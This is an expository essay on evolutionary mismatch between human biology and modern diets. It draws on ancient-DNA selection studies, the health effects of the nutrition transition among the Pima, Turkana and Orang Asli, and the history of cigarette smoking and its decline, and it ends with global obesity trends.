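Lactase and amylase are famous because researchers looked for genes that affect diet. Akbari and colleagues instead searched the whole genome, using their sample of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years. For each variant, they first predicted who would carry it from how closely the people were related. They then checked whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. A variant brought by migrants should follow ancestry, while a variant under steady selection should also become more or less common over time among people of similar ancestry.

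Researchers found 479 places in the genome with more than a 99% probability of selection, whereas the best earlier scan had found 21. Outside a dense group of immune genes, the median selection coefficient was 0.86%. The real number of selected places is probably in the thousands. Even so, steady selection accounts for only about 2% of changes in variant frequency. Migration, chance and selection that kept changing direction account for the rest.

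The selected variants disproportionately affect blood, immunity and inflammation, and to a lesser extent the heart and metabolism. Selection on both groups of traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than in earlier periods. Akbari and colleagues suggest new diets, larger populations and closer contact with farm animals as possible reasons. All three resulted from farming, but selection became this strong only thousands of years after farming began.

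Some of the variants that spread cause disease today. One rose from almost nothing to about 20% over the past 4,000 years, and people with two copies are 19 times as susceptible to coeliac disease, in which gluten from wheat damages the gut. Selection therefore made people less suited to wheat while they were living on it, presumably because the variant protected them from some infection. Another rose to about 9% by 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3%. People with two copies very often develop tuberculosis, so selection may have begun to remove the variant when the disease became common.

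A median selection coefficient of 0.86% for two copies of a variant, or about 0.43% per copy, also implies slow change. At that rate, a variant takes about 511 generations, or 14,300 years, to rise from 10% to 50% in frequency.

### Body fat and the thrifty-gene hypothesis

Traits such as body fat can change faster than any one variant because thousands of variants affect them and selection can shift them all slightly at once. Researchers measure this change with a polygenic score, which adds up the variants a person carries, weighting each by its effect on the trait in people today. Akbari and colleagues found that the average score fell by 1.04 standard deviations per 10,000 years for body fat, 0.91 for waist size, and 0.76 for waist-to-hip ratio. The score for type 2 diabetes fell by 0.43, which just missed their threshold for significance.

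The fall could fit the thrifty-gene hypothesis, which the geneticist James Neel proposed in 1962. Neel argued that genes for storing fat helped people survive when food was scarce and became harmful when it was plentiful. On this view, foragers needed these variants, and selection began to remove them once farming provided a steadier supply of food.

The skeletons of early European farmers show signs of poor nutrition, which is evidence against the hypothesis. Akbari and colleagues respond that famines may have been too rare for carrying extra fat between them to be an advantage. This would reconcile the hypothesis with the skeletons, but it depends on an untested assumption about famine. If the hypothesis is right, West Eurasians have been losing thrifty variants for thousands of years, so their modern obesity can't be due to unchanged forager genes.

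Akbari and colleagues warn against assuming that selection acted on body fat at all. They used variant effects measured in people in industrial societies. A variant that makes someone fatter today by increasing appetite might have had no such effect when no extra food was available. Many of the variants also affect several traits. Those that lower the risk of diabetes overlap heavily with those that today predict more years of schooling, which selection can't have favoured before there were schools. The genetic change is well supported, partly because several of the trends also appear when researchers use effects measured in East Asians, but how it affected ancient people is largely a guess.

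### How fast people have evolved

Laland and Brown estimated that selection of typical strength could shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations. The ancient DNA indicates much slower change, assuming 28 years per generation.

| What changed | Standard deviations per generation | Generations per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A trait under steady selection, as Laland and Brown estimate | 0.04 | 25 |
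| Genetic score for lighter skin, from Akbari and colleagues | 0.005 | 198 |
| Genetic score for body fat, from Akbari and colleagues | 0.003 | 343 |

Skin colour changed fastest among the twelve traits that Akbari and colleagues highlight, but its score still moved about eight times more slowly than Laland and Brown's estimate. The score for body fat moved about fourteen times more slowly than that estimate.

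The units differ. Laland and Brown described the trait, such as how much fat people carry, while Akbari and colleagues measured a genetic score that captures only part of the inherited variation. If a score explains a tenth of the variation in body fat, a fall of 1.04 standard deviations in the score lowers body fat by only about 0.33 standard deviations. Selection on variants that the score leaves out could add to this, so the full genetic change may have been smaller or larger than one standard deviation. But matching Laland and Brown's rate would require a change of about fourteen standard deviations over ten millennia, which is not plausible.

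Their arithmetic is still correct under its assumption of steady selection. But the tuberculosis variant rose and then fell, and selection for extra amylase genes was strong at first and then faded. An average over ten millennia would hide a burst of rapid change lasting 25 generations. Their figure is therefore better understood as the pace selection can achieve for a while than as the usual pace of human evolution.

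Akbari and colleagues' results do support Laland and Brown's more basic point that human evolution did not stop in the Stone Age. If so many variants had been under equally strong and steady selection for tens of thousands of years, populations should by now have many completely different variants, but they have very few. Either selection intensified after people began to farm, or it has often changed direction. Both explanations fit a species that keeps altering its own environment.

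But the same results count against rapid genetic adaptation to such changes. If selection was still removing fat-storing variants thousands of years after farming began, then either people had remained poorly adapted throughout, or conditions kept changing before they could adapt. Genetic adaptation through amylase still took millennia, even though it is close to the best case, with useful variation already common and strong early selection.

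Genetic change in response to industrial food has hardly begun. At the body-fat score's rate of change, the eight or nine generations since the Industrial Revolution would produce a shift of about 0.025 standard deviations, and the three generations since the mid-twentieth century would produce less than 0.01. At Laland and Brown's faster rate, the shifts would be a third and an eighth of a standard deviation, respectively.

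## What happened when traditional diets were replaced

Genes have barely changed since industrial food arrived, so people who switch to it now have much the same biology as their great-grandparents. Some communities made the switch within a lifetime, and researchers can compare them with close relatives who did not. These comparisons show large differences in health, although other things changed along with food in every case.

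### The nutrition transition

The nutrition transition is the replacement of traditional diets by refined, energy-dense and industrially made food as societies grow richer and more urban. The American nutrition researcher Barry Popkin placed it within a sequence of five stages in 1993. *Nutrition Transition in Europe* describes them as follows:

1. Collecting food: people eat a lot of carbohydrate and fibre and little saturated fat.
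2. Famine: cereals dominate the diet, and nutritional deficiencies appear.
3. Receding famine: people eat more fruit, vegetables and animal protein, and less of the starchy staples.
4. Degenerative disease: people eat a lot of fat, sugar and processed food, and little fibre.
5. Behavioural change: people deliberately cut calories and fat, eat more vegetables and unrefined carbohydrates, and exercise more.

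A country can be in several stages at once. In Pakistan, 31% of women in the poorest tenth of the population are underweight, while 66% in the richest tenth are overweight or obese, according to *Socioeconomic inequalities in the prevalence of underweight, overweight, and obesity among women*.

The fifth stage is the kind of cultural repair that Laland and Brown would expect, but there is little sign of it so far. *Nutritional research is moving to a whole-diet approach, time for food policy* places the United Kingdom in the fourth stage and calls the fifth "largely hypothetical" thirty years after Popkin described it. The richest women in Colombia, Kyrgyzstan, Peru and Jordan, who can most easily afford the change, may be entering it.

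### Why people changed what they ate

Some peoples lost the land or water that fed them. The Akimel O'odham of Arizona, whom most researchers call the Pima, grew wheat, maize and beans, gathered saguaro fruit, hunted and fished. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that settlers upstream took over their water supply around 1890. The Pima then depended on shops and government rations, mainly sugar, white flour and lard. In Peninsular Malaysia, deforestation and government resettlement have pushed many of the Indigenous Orang Asli from foraging and farming into wage work (*Divergent biological consequences of APOE isoforms across industrialized and non-industrial environments*).

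Wage work gives people money for food but leaves them less time to prepare it. Lime-treated maize takes 14 to 15 hours to make, and bitter cassava takes several hours of labour a day, so people with jobs in town have a good reason to buy bread instead. Many herders in Kenya have moved to towns for such jobs, partly because droughts have made herding harder.

Industrial food also reaches people who do not move away. Between 1995 and 2010, the remote Maycoba district in Sonora, Mexico, gained paved roads, electricity and food shops. *Dietary Patterns as Characterized by Food Processing Levels* found a common pattern of eating bought bread, sugar, rice and pasta in rural Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda.

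Governments affect what people eat through trade policy and subsidies, which can make flour, sugar and oil cheaper than local food. Companies influence demand directly, and *Feeding the world healthily* lists the production, availability and marketing of processed food among the main causes of the transition. These causes call for different remedies. For example, a doctor's advice can't help a family return to farming if it has lost its river water.

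### The Pima of Arizona and Mexico

According to *Dietary Transitions and Health Outcomes in Four Populations*, fewer than 1% of adult Pima in Arizona had diabetes in 1940, compared with 4% in 1955 and 30% in 1963. More thorough testing may explain some of the increase, but obesity was rising too, and by 1971 most Pima adults were obese. At the time of the steepest rise, they ate about 2,780 calories a day, more than most Americans, but got 61% of their calories from carbohydrate and only 24% from fat.

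Other Pima live in Maycoba, Mexico. Their ancestors separated from the Arizona Pima 700 to 1,000 years ago, according to *Effects of a traditional lifestyle on obesity in Pima Indians* (1994). In 1995, researchers gave adults in Maycoba glucose tolerance tests and compared the results with those from Arizona. Type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin and blood sugar stays too high, affected 6.9% of the Mexican Pima and 38% of the Arizona Pima. In Mexico, 6.5% of men and 19.8% of women were obese, compared with 63.8% of men and 74.8% of women in Arizona.

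A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports that most known diabetes variants are about equally common in the two Pima groups, but that the groups differ markedly in a region of immune genes. Small genetic differences are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap in diabetes. However, the comparison can't separate the effects of diet and exercise, because the Mexican Pima did more physical work and also ate less fat and more fibre.

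*Environmentally Driven Increases in Type 2 Diabetes and Obesity in Pima Indians* (Esparza-Romero, Valencia and colleagues, 2015) reports a repeat of the survey in 2010, after the roads and shops had arrived, with 359 Pima and 251 of their non-Pima neighbours. The figures in the table are all adjusted to the age and sex mix of the people surveyed in 2010, so the 1995 figure for diabetes among the Pima differs slightly from the 6.9% in the earlier study.

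| Group in Maycoba | Obesity, 1995 | Obesity, 2010 | Diabetes, 1995 | Diabetes, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 13.2% | 26.6% | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| Non-Pima | 19.4% | 32.1% | 2.5% | 9.6% |

Obesity doubled among the Pima, but diabetes increased significantly only among their non-Pima neighbours, whose lives had changed more. Non-Pima men had access to an average of 8.6 of 15 modern conveniences, such as cars and refrigerators, while Pima men had access to 4.5. The typical non-Pima man went from 13.7 to 9 hours of hard physical work a week, and the typical Pima man still did 17.7 hours. Chaudhari, Begay and Schulz (2013) found that people in the area still lived largely by subsistence, though their gardens had shrunk and held fewer kinds of crops.

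After Esparza-Romero and colleagues adjusted for conveniences and hard work, being Pima made no significant difference to the risk of diabetes. Their estimate is imprecise, though, and compatible with odds anywhere from 27% lower to three times higher. The share of Pima with impaired glucose tolerance alone, which often precedes diabetes, rose from 4.7% to 10.4%, so more cases may follow.

A study of 575 Pima in Arizona comes closer to isolating the effect of diet. The trade publication Just Food reports that those who had adopted an "Anglo" diet were three times as likely to develop diabetes over six years as those who ate more traditionally. But people chose their own diets, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

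### The Turkana, from herding to city life

The Turkana of north-west Kenya are traditionally nomadic herders who get about 62% of their calories from milk and 12% from meat, fat and blood. Some have given up herding but stayed in the same remote area, and others have moved to cities in central Kenya. *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health* (Lea, Martins and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,226 adults from all three groups. The last column of the table gives the average share of a person's measurements, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, that fell in the range American health bodies treat as a sign of disease.

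| Group | Women who often use sugar | Measurements in the unhealthy range |
|---|---|---|
| Herders | 3% | 4.0% |
| Rural, no longer herding | 47% | 6.8% |
| Urban | 95% | 13.4% |
| United States | not recorded | 38.8% |

No herder was obese. Rural people who had stopped herding ate far more sugar, oil and salt than herders, but did not differ significantly from them on any of ten individual measurements of health. City dwellers did worse than both rural groups on most of these measurements. Lea and colleagues infer that health suffers only after a way of life has changed past some threshold, perhaps because rural people who buy sugar still do a lot of physical work.

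The threshold is plausible, but three groups are too few to distinguish a threshold from a gradual change. The combined measure in the table was also already significantly worse among rural people who had stopped herding. *The effects of lifestyle change on indicators of cardiometabolic health* found a more gradual pattern among the Daasanach, another herding people of the region, whose blood pressure was higher the closer they lived to a market.

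Watowich, Arner and colleagues (2026), in *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*, extended the work to about 3,700 Turkana and 1,119 Orang Asli. To their surprise, housing, electricity, plumbing and possessions predicted health better than diet did in both groups. This is weak evidence that food matters less than buildings, because their measure of bought food covered only sugar, salt and cooking oil and relied on people's memories of how often they ate them. Whether a house has electricity is easy to record accurately, and people who live in one that does have probably also had shops nearby for years and probably walk less. Urban Turkana also eat two or three meals a day, while rural people typically eat one.

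Lea, Caldas and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptations to water stress and pastoralism in the Turkana of northwest Kenya*, scanned 308 Turkana genomes and found signs of recent selection near eight genes. The best supported is *STC1*, which becomes more active in the kidney when the body is short of water. That would be useful to desert herders, 89% of whom were at least mildly dehydrated when tested. The researchers estimate a selection coefficient of about 0.041, which is strong selection, but warn that this depends on uncertain assumptions about population history.

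They also looked for signs of mismatch among urban Turkana, who had different levels of two blood markers of kidney function. Genes whose activity differed between city and countryside tended to lie near DNA with stronger signs of selection. City life therefore seems to affect some of the systems that selection shaped. To show that the selected variants now cause harm, researchers would need to find that carriers are less healthy than non-carriers in the city but not in the desert. The paper reports no such comparison, so it lacks the evidence of harm that Lloyd and colleagues would require for a mismatch claim.

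### What migrants keep and what their children face

Turkana who move to a city are more likely to keep eating some traditional foods than others. More than 90% of herders regularly consume milk, red meat and blood. In the city, 47% still regularly drink milk and 31% regularly eat red meat, but nobody reports consuming blood. This is probably because city shops sell milk, while a family without a herd has no easy source of fresh blood.

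Diets can change just as much for people who don't move. *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses to understand variation* reports that 93% of Orang Asli aged 80 to 90 eat less wild meat than they did as children.

In 2020, Lea and colleagues found that among the Turkana, living in a city as an adult was associated with a 5.7% higher body mass index. Being born in a densely populated place was associated with a further 3.3%, wherever the person lived later. The two effects were additive, so migrants' city-born children face a greater risk than the migrants themselves. They found no evidence for the theory that people who move from poor villages to cities should suffer most because their bodies developed to suit scarcity rather than plenty.

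Some of the risk of diabetes can begin before birth. *Diabetes and Mexicans* describes a study of Arizona Pima aged 20 to 24. Diabetes affected 1.4% of those whose mothers never had it, 8.6% of those whose mothers developed it after the birth and 45.5% of those whose mothers had it during pregnancy. Mothers who developed diabetes after the birth probably carried many of the same genetic risks as those who had it during pregnancy, so much of the difference between 8.6% and 45.5% likely comes from conditions in the womb. Diabetes could therefore remain common for a generation after the food supply improved, a delay much like the momentum in Laland and colleagues' model.

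### Returning to traditional food

If the new way of life causes the disease, returning to the old one should help. In *Marked improvement in carbohydrate and lipid metabolism in diabetic Australian aborigines* (1984), the nutrition researcher Kerin O'Dea tested this with ten middle-aged, overweight Aboriginal Australians with diabetes from the Mowanjum community in Western Australia. They spent seven weeks living as hunter-gatherers in their traditional country and lost an average of 8 kg. Their fasting blood sugar fell from 11.6 to 6.6 millimoles per litre, just below the level that doctors now use to diagnose diabetes, and their triglycerides, a type of blood fat, fell by 70%.

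Each person ate only about 1,200 calories a day. Eight kilograms of body fat store roughly 62,000 calories, or about 1,260 for each day of the trip, so a person who used 2,460 calories a day and ate 1,200 would lose that much on any food. O'Dea had no control group that lost the same weight on shop food, so the experiment can't show whether wild food had any benefit beyond weight loss. In *Nutrition and indigenous health* (O'Dea, 2016), she writes that medically supervised weight loss can also reverse diabetes if it starts early enough.

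A slightly larger programme in Waianae, Hawaii, shows that people don't have to forage to benefit. Twenty obese Native Hawaiians ate as much traditional food as they wanted for three weeks without becoming more active, and lost an average of 7.8 kg. Some of the weight they lost must have been water, because losing that much fat would have required a daily deficit of about 2,860 calories. The programme had no control group either, but it suggests that people eat fewer calories when their food is bulky and unrefined.

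Both programmes lasted only weeks, and participants had little other food to choose from. In 1988, a community in central Australia began a much longer programme, which promoted healthier eating and living rather than a full return to traditional food. *Increase in prevalence of obesity and diabetes and decrease in plasma cholesterol* (McDermott, Rowley and colleagues, 2000) compared surveys from 1987, 1991 and 1995. Cholesterol fell, but obesity and diabetes became more common. There was no comparison community, so they might have increased even faster without the programme, but advice and better food in the shop were not enough to reverse the trend.

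### Novel food or lost control

Mismatch theorists would explain these cases mainly by biology, arguing that human bodies cope badly with cheap calories and little exercise. Another explanation is dispossession, in which people lose a working cultural inheritance of crops, recipes and skills, along with control over what food is available to them.

If biology alone can cause the harm, people who adopt the new diet and do less physical work should become ill whether or not they were forced to change. If the harm requires dispossession, people who keep their land and freely choose the new foods should largely avoid it.

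Maycoba is the best test because most families there kept growing food, yet obesity rose sharply among both Pima and non-Pima as conveniences spread. Among the Turkana, richer herders are healthier than poorer ones, but in the city richer people are less healthy, which is hard to explain if powerlessness makes people ill. Watowich and colleagues also report that lifestyle change had similar effects on the Turkana and the Orang Asli despite their different histories. This is weaker evidence, because both groups include people who chose to change and people who had to. Overall, the results favour a biological explanation of how people become ill.

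Increases in diabetes after traditional diets were replaced don't show that some peoples are genetically more vulnerable to it. In Mexico City, prediabetes affected 19.2% of adults in the tenth of the sample with the least Indigenous ancestry and 26.3% of those in one of the highest tenths, according to *The effect of Indigenous American genomic ancestry on type 2 diabetes*. Genes could be responsible for the difference, but so could poverty, discrimination or diabetes in pregnancy. *Emergence versus Reductionism in Science Publications* argues that diet explains much more of Native American diabetes than the "thrifty genes" geneticists have long blamed, and cites the rapid rise of diabetes in India.

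Dispossession better explains who is exposed to the new diet first and who can escape it. The Arizona Pima ate flour and lard because they no longer had the water to grow their own crops. Diabetes was still rare among them fifty years after they lost the water, but the loss had left them dependent on food that other people supplied. In Australia too, O'Dea finds that diabetes is worst among the most disadvantaged.

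The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If only biology matters, any diet that keeps people lean should work, whoever provides it, but if control matters as well, improvements should last longer where communities run their own shops, farms or water supplies. None of these studies compares communities that have such control with similar ones that don't.

### Who builds the food environment

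Laland and Brown's claim that people build the world to suit themselves is ambiguous, because the people who build an environment may not be the ones who live with the results. The settlers who diverted the Pima's water were improving their own farms, which counts as niche construction but gives no reason to expect the Pima to benefit.

Suppose someone makes a change that brings them a benefit *b* and causes a total harm *h*, of which they suffer a share *a*. They gain overall whenever *b* is greater than *ah*. A woman who processes cassava for her family bears much of the harm if she does it badly, so *a* is large and she has good reason to be careful. For settlers upstream, *a* was close to zero, so the change was worth making for them even if it did great harm downstream.

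Food companies are somewhere in between. They can't force people to buy, so they have to offer food that is tasty, cheap and convenient, which does benefit a tired worker or a family that used to go hungry. But a company learns within days whether a product sells, while the diabetes the product contributes to appears decades later and costs the company almost nothing. A company that made its food less tempting to protect its customers' health would probably lose them to a competitor. O'Dea blames much of the rise in diabetes among Indigenous Australians on the declining quality of the food supply and the promotion of processed food and drinks.

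Trial and error therefore mainly makes industrial food sell better. Traditional cooks could also miss a slow harm, but they had no financial interest in its continuing. Once research identifies a harm in industrial food, eaters still have to persuade or compel sellers to change, which the Tukanoans never had to do to make their cassava safe.

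## The rise and fall of cigarette smoking

Governments eventually compelled cigarette sellers to change. Laland and Brown list destructive drug abuse among the exceptions to their claim that people adapt well, but the decline of smoking is a good example of the cultural repair they describe. In Britain, 45.6% of adults smoked in 1974 and fewer than 10% did in 2025, a decline far too fast for genetic change to have caused. Two studies had shown in 1950 that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, but cigarettes killed millions of people before most smokers quit.

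### Smoke that people could inhale

Europeans took up tobacco in the sixteenth century and smoked it mostly in pipes, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Smoking and Health* (1962). Pipe smoke tends to be alkaline and harsh, so smokers usually keep it in the mouth, which absorbs nicotine slowly. In the nineteenth century, American growers learned to cure the leaves with heat from flues. This method keeps more sugar in the leaf and makes the smoke milder and more acidic, so people can inhale it. Inhaled nicotine reaches the brain in about 10 to 20 seconds and acts on receptors that evolved to respond to one of the body's signalling chemicals. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and takes ten puffs from each gets 200 of these doses a day.

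Hand-rolling kept cigarettes fairly expensive until the 1880s, when James Bonsack's machine could make about 120,000 a day, the output of forty or more workers. *Maintaining momentum*, a history of lung cancer in the United States, also credits mass marketing, the two world wars and advertisements that presented smoking as desirable or even healthy for the rise in smoking. American adults smoked an average of 54 cigarettes a year in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, or nearly twelve a day, counting nonsmokers. In Britain in 1948, 82% of men smoked some form of tobacco and 41% of women smoked, according to the campaigning charity ASH.

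### Decades between smoking and cancer

Doctors rarely saw lung cancer before 1900. *This is not a pipe* puts the delay between the spread of cigarettes and the lung cancer epidemic at about 25 years. Among American men, annual deaths from the disease rose from 4.9 per 100,000 in 1930 to 75.6 in 1990, more than 25 years after cigarette consumption peaked. The rate has since fallen by more than half.

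Britain had a similar delay. Smoking among women peaked at 45% in the mid-1960s, but smoking's share of deaths among women aged 35 to 69 peaked only in the late 1980s, at about a quarter, according to Cancer Research UK (2005). Men had taken up cigarettes earlier, and in the 1960s tobacco caused half of all deaths among men in that age group.

This delay made the cause hard to see. Most smokers never get lung cancer, and when four-fifths of men smoked, there were few non-smokers to compare them with. The German-born doctor Isaac Adler suggested a link in 1912, but others blamed car exhaust, poison gas from the First World War or the influenza pandemic of 1918, or thought that doctors were getting better at diagnosis. Two German studies, published in 1939 and 1943, found that most lung cancer patients smoked. English-speaking scientists largely overlooked them until much later, partly because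 of the war (*The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*). In Britain, Ernest Kennaway pointed to cigarettes after examining death certificates. *Medicine and the Public* explains that this work had little influence because many doctors did not yet accept statistical correlations as a legitimate explanation.

In 1948, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began comparing several hundred lung cancer patients with several hundred people without the disease. Doll expected cars or newly tarred roads to be to blame, but the only big difference was that almost all the cancer patients had been smokers (*Smoking and death*). Doll and Hill published this result in 1950, the same year Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reached a similar conclusion in the United States.

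Studies that ask people about their past after they have become ill can get biased answers. Doll and Hill therefore asked 40,701 British doctors about their smoking and began a follow-up that eventually lasted 50 years, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*. Research that followed healthy people in this way found that smoking 35 cigarettes a day made death from lung cancer 40 times as likely. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* dates scientific acceptance of the link to 1954.

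### How cigarette companies created doubt

Cigarette companies responded by making the evidence look weaker than it was. In January 1954, American manufacturers published a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers, denying there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. Much of the research they funded looked for other causes of cancer. In 1969, an executive at the American cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The companies also sold filtered and "light" cigarettes, which produced less tar and nicotine in machine tests but did little to protect smokers, who took deeper puffs to get the same nicotine. Many smokers worried about cancer switched to these cigarettes when they might otherwise have quit.

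This niche construction hindered correction. People learn about slow harms mainly from what others say and do, and the companies changed what they heard. Even doctors set a bad example. In *Tobacco in my time*, Tunstall-Pedoe (2024) recalls a school biology class that displayed a cigarette end with the mock-Latin label "Fagendia cancercausia". A year later, most of the interviewers at a London medical school smoked during the interviews, so a student who copied these successful doctors would have learned to smoke.

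Publishing the evidence was therefore not enough. Between 1948 and the mid-1960s, smoking among British women rose from 41% to 45%. In 1974, 24 years after Doll and Hill's first study, half of British men still smoked.

### What reduced smoking

The table shows the share of adults who smoked cigarettes. The British figures are from ASH and cover people aged 16 and over. The American figures are from the National Health Interview Survey, and Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026) gives the latest.

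| Year | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | no government survey | 42.4% |
| 1974 | 45.6% | 37.1% |
| 1990 | 30.0% | 25.5% |
| 2010 | 20.3% | 19.3% |
| 2018 | 16.6% | 13.7% |
| 2025 | 8.7% | 9.1% |

The official figure for the whole United Kingdom in 2025 is slightly higher, at 9.8%, or about 4.9 million people. It is from a larger survey of people aged 18 and over, published in the Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK*. British smokers also smoke less than they used to. Between 1974 and 2025, their average fell from 18.4 to 10.9 cigarettes a day for men and from 13.7 to 9.0 for women.

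Fortune (2026) attributes the American decline to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, public education and the reduced acceptability of smoking in public. These factors overlapped for decades, so the national figures can't show how much each contributed.

The evidence is strongest for price. In rich countries, a 10% price increase typically reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%, because some people quit and others smoke less. But some smokers switch to cheaper tobacco. Between 1990 and 2011, the share of British smokers who mainly rolled their own cigarettes rose from 18% to 40% among men and from 2% to 26% among women. ASH thinks this is most likely because ready-made cigarettes had become less affordable and smoking more concentrated among the poor.

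Britain banned television advertisements for cigarettes in 1965, and the United States banned them on television and radio from 1971. Partial bans like these had little effect on smoking because companies could advertise elsewhere, while bans that cover nearly all promotion work better. Warnings appeared on American packs in 1966 and on British ones in 1971. The effect of the warnings is harder to measure because nearly all smokers in a country began to see them at the same time.

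Much later, in 2006 and 2007, the countries of the United Kingdom banned smoking in enclosed workplaces, including pubs. Smoking in Britain had fallen by 3.9 percentage points between 2002 and 2006, but fell by only 1.7 points between 2006 and 2010. The bans protected bar staff and other non-smokers from smoke but did not visibly speed up the decline.

Many smokers know the danger and still can't stop. In 2025, 52% of British smokers said they intended to quit and 16% said they did not. Nicotine gum and patches raise an attempt's chance of success by about half, though most attempts still fail.

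Much of the recent decline in smoking has come from people never starting. Between 2011 and 2025, the share of British adults who had never smoked rose from 46.7% to 64.1%, and smoking among people aged 18 to 24 fell from 25.7% to 7.2%. The share of former smokers, calculated by subtracting current smokers and those who had never smoked from the total, fell from about 33% to 26%. People were still quitting, but older former smokers were dying and fewer young people were taking up the habit. The decline depended partly on one generation replacing another, as genetic change does.

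### Vaping as a substitute

E-cigarettes heat a nicotine liquid instead of burning tobacco, so users inhale far fewer toxic chemicals. They remove much of the harm without ending the addiction, rather as glasses compensate for short sight without curing it. Peter Hajek led a British trial of 886 smokers in which 18% of those given e-cigarettes had stopped smoking a year later, compared with 9.9% of those given patches, gum or similar products. But 80% of the quitters in the e-cigarette group were still vaping.

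Vapers outnumbered smokers in Britain for the first time in 2024, according to the BBC's *Vapers overtake smokers for first time in Britain*. In 2025, 9.9% of people aged 16 and over vaped, up from 6.4% in 2020. *Notes from the Field*, by Arrazola, Husten and colleagues, reports that between 2017 and 2023 the number of adults in the United States who smoked only cigarettes fell by about 6.8 million, while the number who used only e-cigarettes rose by about 7.2 million. These totals are consistent with vaping replacing smoking, but they don't show that the same people switched.

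Vaping also attracts people who might never have smoked. WHO (2025) estimates that at least 14.7 million children aged 13 to 15 use e-cigarettes. In half of the 63 countries with comparable surveys, children of this age were at least nine times as likely to vape as adults. E-cigarettes have been widely available for less than twenty years, so any disease that takes as long as lung cancer to develop would only now be starting to appear.

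### Who still smokes

Smoking has declined least among poorer people. In the United Kingdom, 16.9% of people in routine and manual jobs smoke, compared with 5.9% of managers and professionals. The figure is 23.2% among tenants in social housing and 40.5% among people in England with serious mental illness. In the United States in 2021, about 30% of adults whose highest qualification was a high-school equivalency certificate smoked, compared with about 3% of those with a graduate degree.

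When smoking fell among professionals, it did not fall soon afterwards among manual workers. This suggests that people mostly copy those around them rather than simply copying those with higher status, and that stress and addiction make quitting harder for the poor.

The pattern across countries is different. WHO estimates that 9.7% of adults in low-income countries smoked in 2024, compared with 11.5% in lower-middle-income, 21.2% in upper-middle-income and 19.2% in high-income countries. Many poor countries have low rates because cigarettes never became as common there as in Britain, so they had less smoking to reduce.

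The share of adults worldwide who use any kind of tobacco, including chewing tobacco but not e-cigarettes, fell from 33.1% in 2000 to 19.5% in 2024. The number of users fell much less, from 1.38 billion to 1.20 billion, because the population grew. Five-sixths of users are men. In Indonesia, 59.3% of men and only 2.7% of women use tobacco, and in China 44.2% of men and 1.5% of women do. In Serbia, unusually, a slightly larger share of women (40.2%) than men (39.2%) use it. Use among European women has fallen slowly, and in November 2026 WHO called it "worrying" (Euronews' *Tobacco use among European women and girls is ‘worrying,’ WHO says* (2026)).

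Progress can also reverse. WHO finds that tobacco use is increasing in 12 countries, and the number of users is still growing in Africa and the eastern Mediterranean even though the share of people there who use tobacco has fallen.

### How fast the repair was

The share of British adults who do not smoke rose from 54.4% to 91.3% in 51 years, or less than two generations. A gene variant with a 1.5% advantage per copy, about what ancient DNA suggests for lactase persistence, would take about 145 generations, or 4,100 years, to rise in frequency from 54.4% to 91.3%. Selection against smoking would probably be weaker, since most people killed by smoking die after they have had their children. Cultural change was at least 80 times faster, as Laland and Brown would predict.

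British and American smoking rates fell slowly, taking about three-quarters of a century after the studies of 1950 to drop below 10%. Tobacco killed 6.3 million people in the United Kingdom between 1950 and 2000, and smoking killed about 41 million in the United States, Britain and Canada between 1960 and 2020.

Imitation helped to cause the smoking epidemic, as young people copied parents, soldiers, film stars and doctors who smoked, so imitation alone would probably not have ended it. It began to help only after researchers had identified the danger and governments had taxed cigarettes and restricted tobacco companies, as more young people grew up among adults who did not smoke.

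This makes smoking an encouraging precedent for obesity, but not a close one, since people can quit smoking entirely but still have to eat. Smoking also still kills about 80,000 people a year in the United Kingdom and, with second-hand smoke, more than 480,000 in the United States, according to KTVU's *Cigarette smoking rates in US hit historic low among adults* (2026). From 1 January 2027, British shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, as Xinhua's *Smoking rate in Britain falls to record low* (2026) reports. The law does not apply to most of today's smokers, so it will take decades to have its full effect on deaths.

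## Why obesity has persisted, and what drugs have changed

In the early 1960s, more than 40% of American adults smoked and about 13% were obese. Smoking has since fallen to 9.1%, while obesity has risen to about 40%. Doctors have warned about both for decades, so ignorance of the danger can't explain why Americans corrected only one.

### Where obesity is rising and where it has stopped

Doctors usually define adult obesity as a body mass index of 30 or more. The index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a person 1.75 metres tall reaches 30 at about 92 kg. *The rising burden of obesity-linked cancers in Saudi Arabia* reports that 3.2% of men and 6.4% of women worldwide were obese in 1975. By 2022, 14% of men and 18.5% of women were obese, or about 878 million adults, according to *The Weight of Cardiovascular Diseases*. So were 159 million children and adolescents.

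These totals combine countries with very different trends. Zhou, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Obesity rise plateaus in developed nations and accelerates in developing nations*, used 4,050 studies that measured the height and weight of 232 million people to estimate obesity in 200 countries from 1980 to 2024. In most rich Western countries, the increase among children slowed during the 1990s and had stopped by the mid-2000s. The increase among adults slowed about a decade later. By 2024 adult obesity was falling in Spain and Italy, and among women in France, though by less than half a percentage point a year.

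Where obesity has levelled off, its prevalence varies widely. About 11% of French adults are obese, compared with 25 to 43% in rich English-speaking countries. In most poor and middle-income countries, obesity is still rising, often faster than before. Among women in 84 countries and men in 109, it increased more in 2024 than in any other year since 1980.

The plateaus began before sugar taxes and modern weight-loss drugs, so neither can have caused them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that healthier food became easier to get, at least for people with more money and education, and that eating customs also matter. Cheap, plentiful food evidently doesn't make every population equally fat. But an adaptive lag can stop growing while it is still large, so a plateau doesn't show that the lag has closed.

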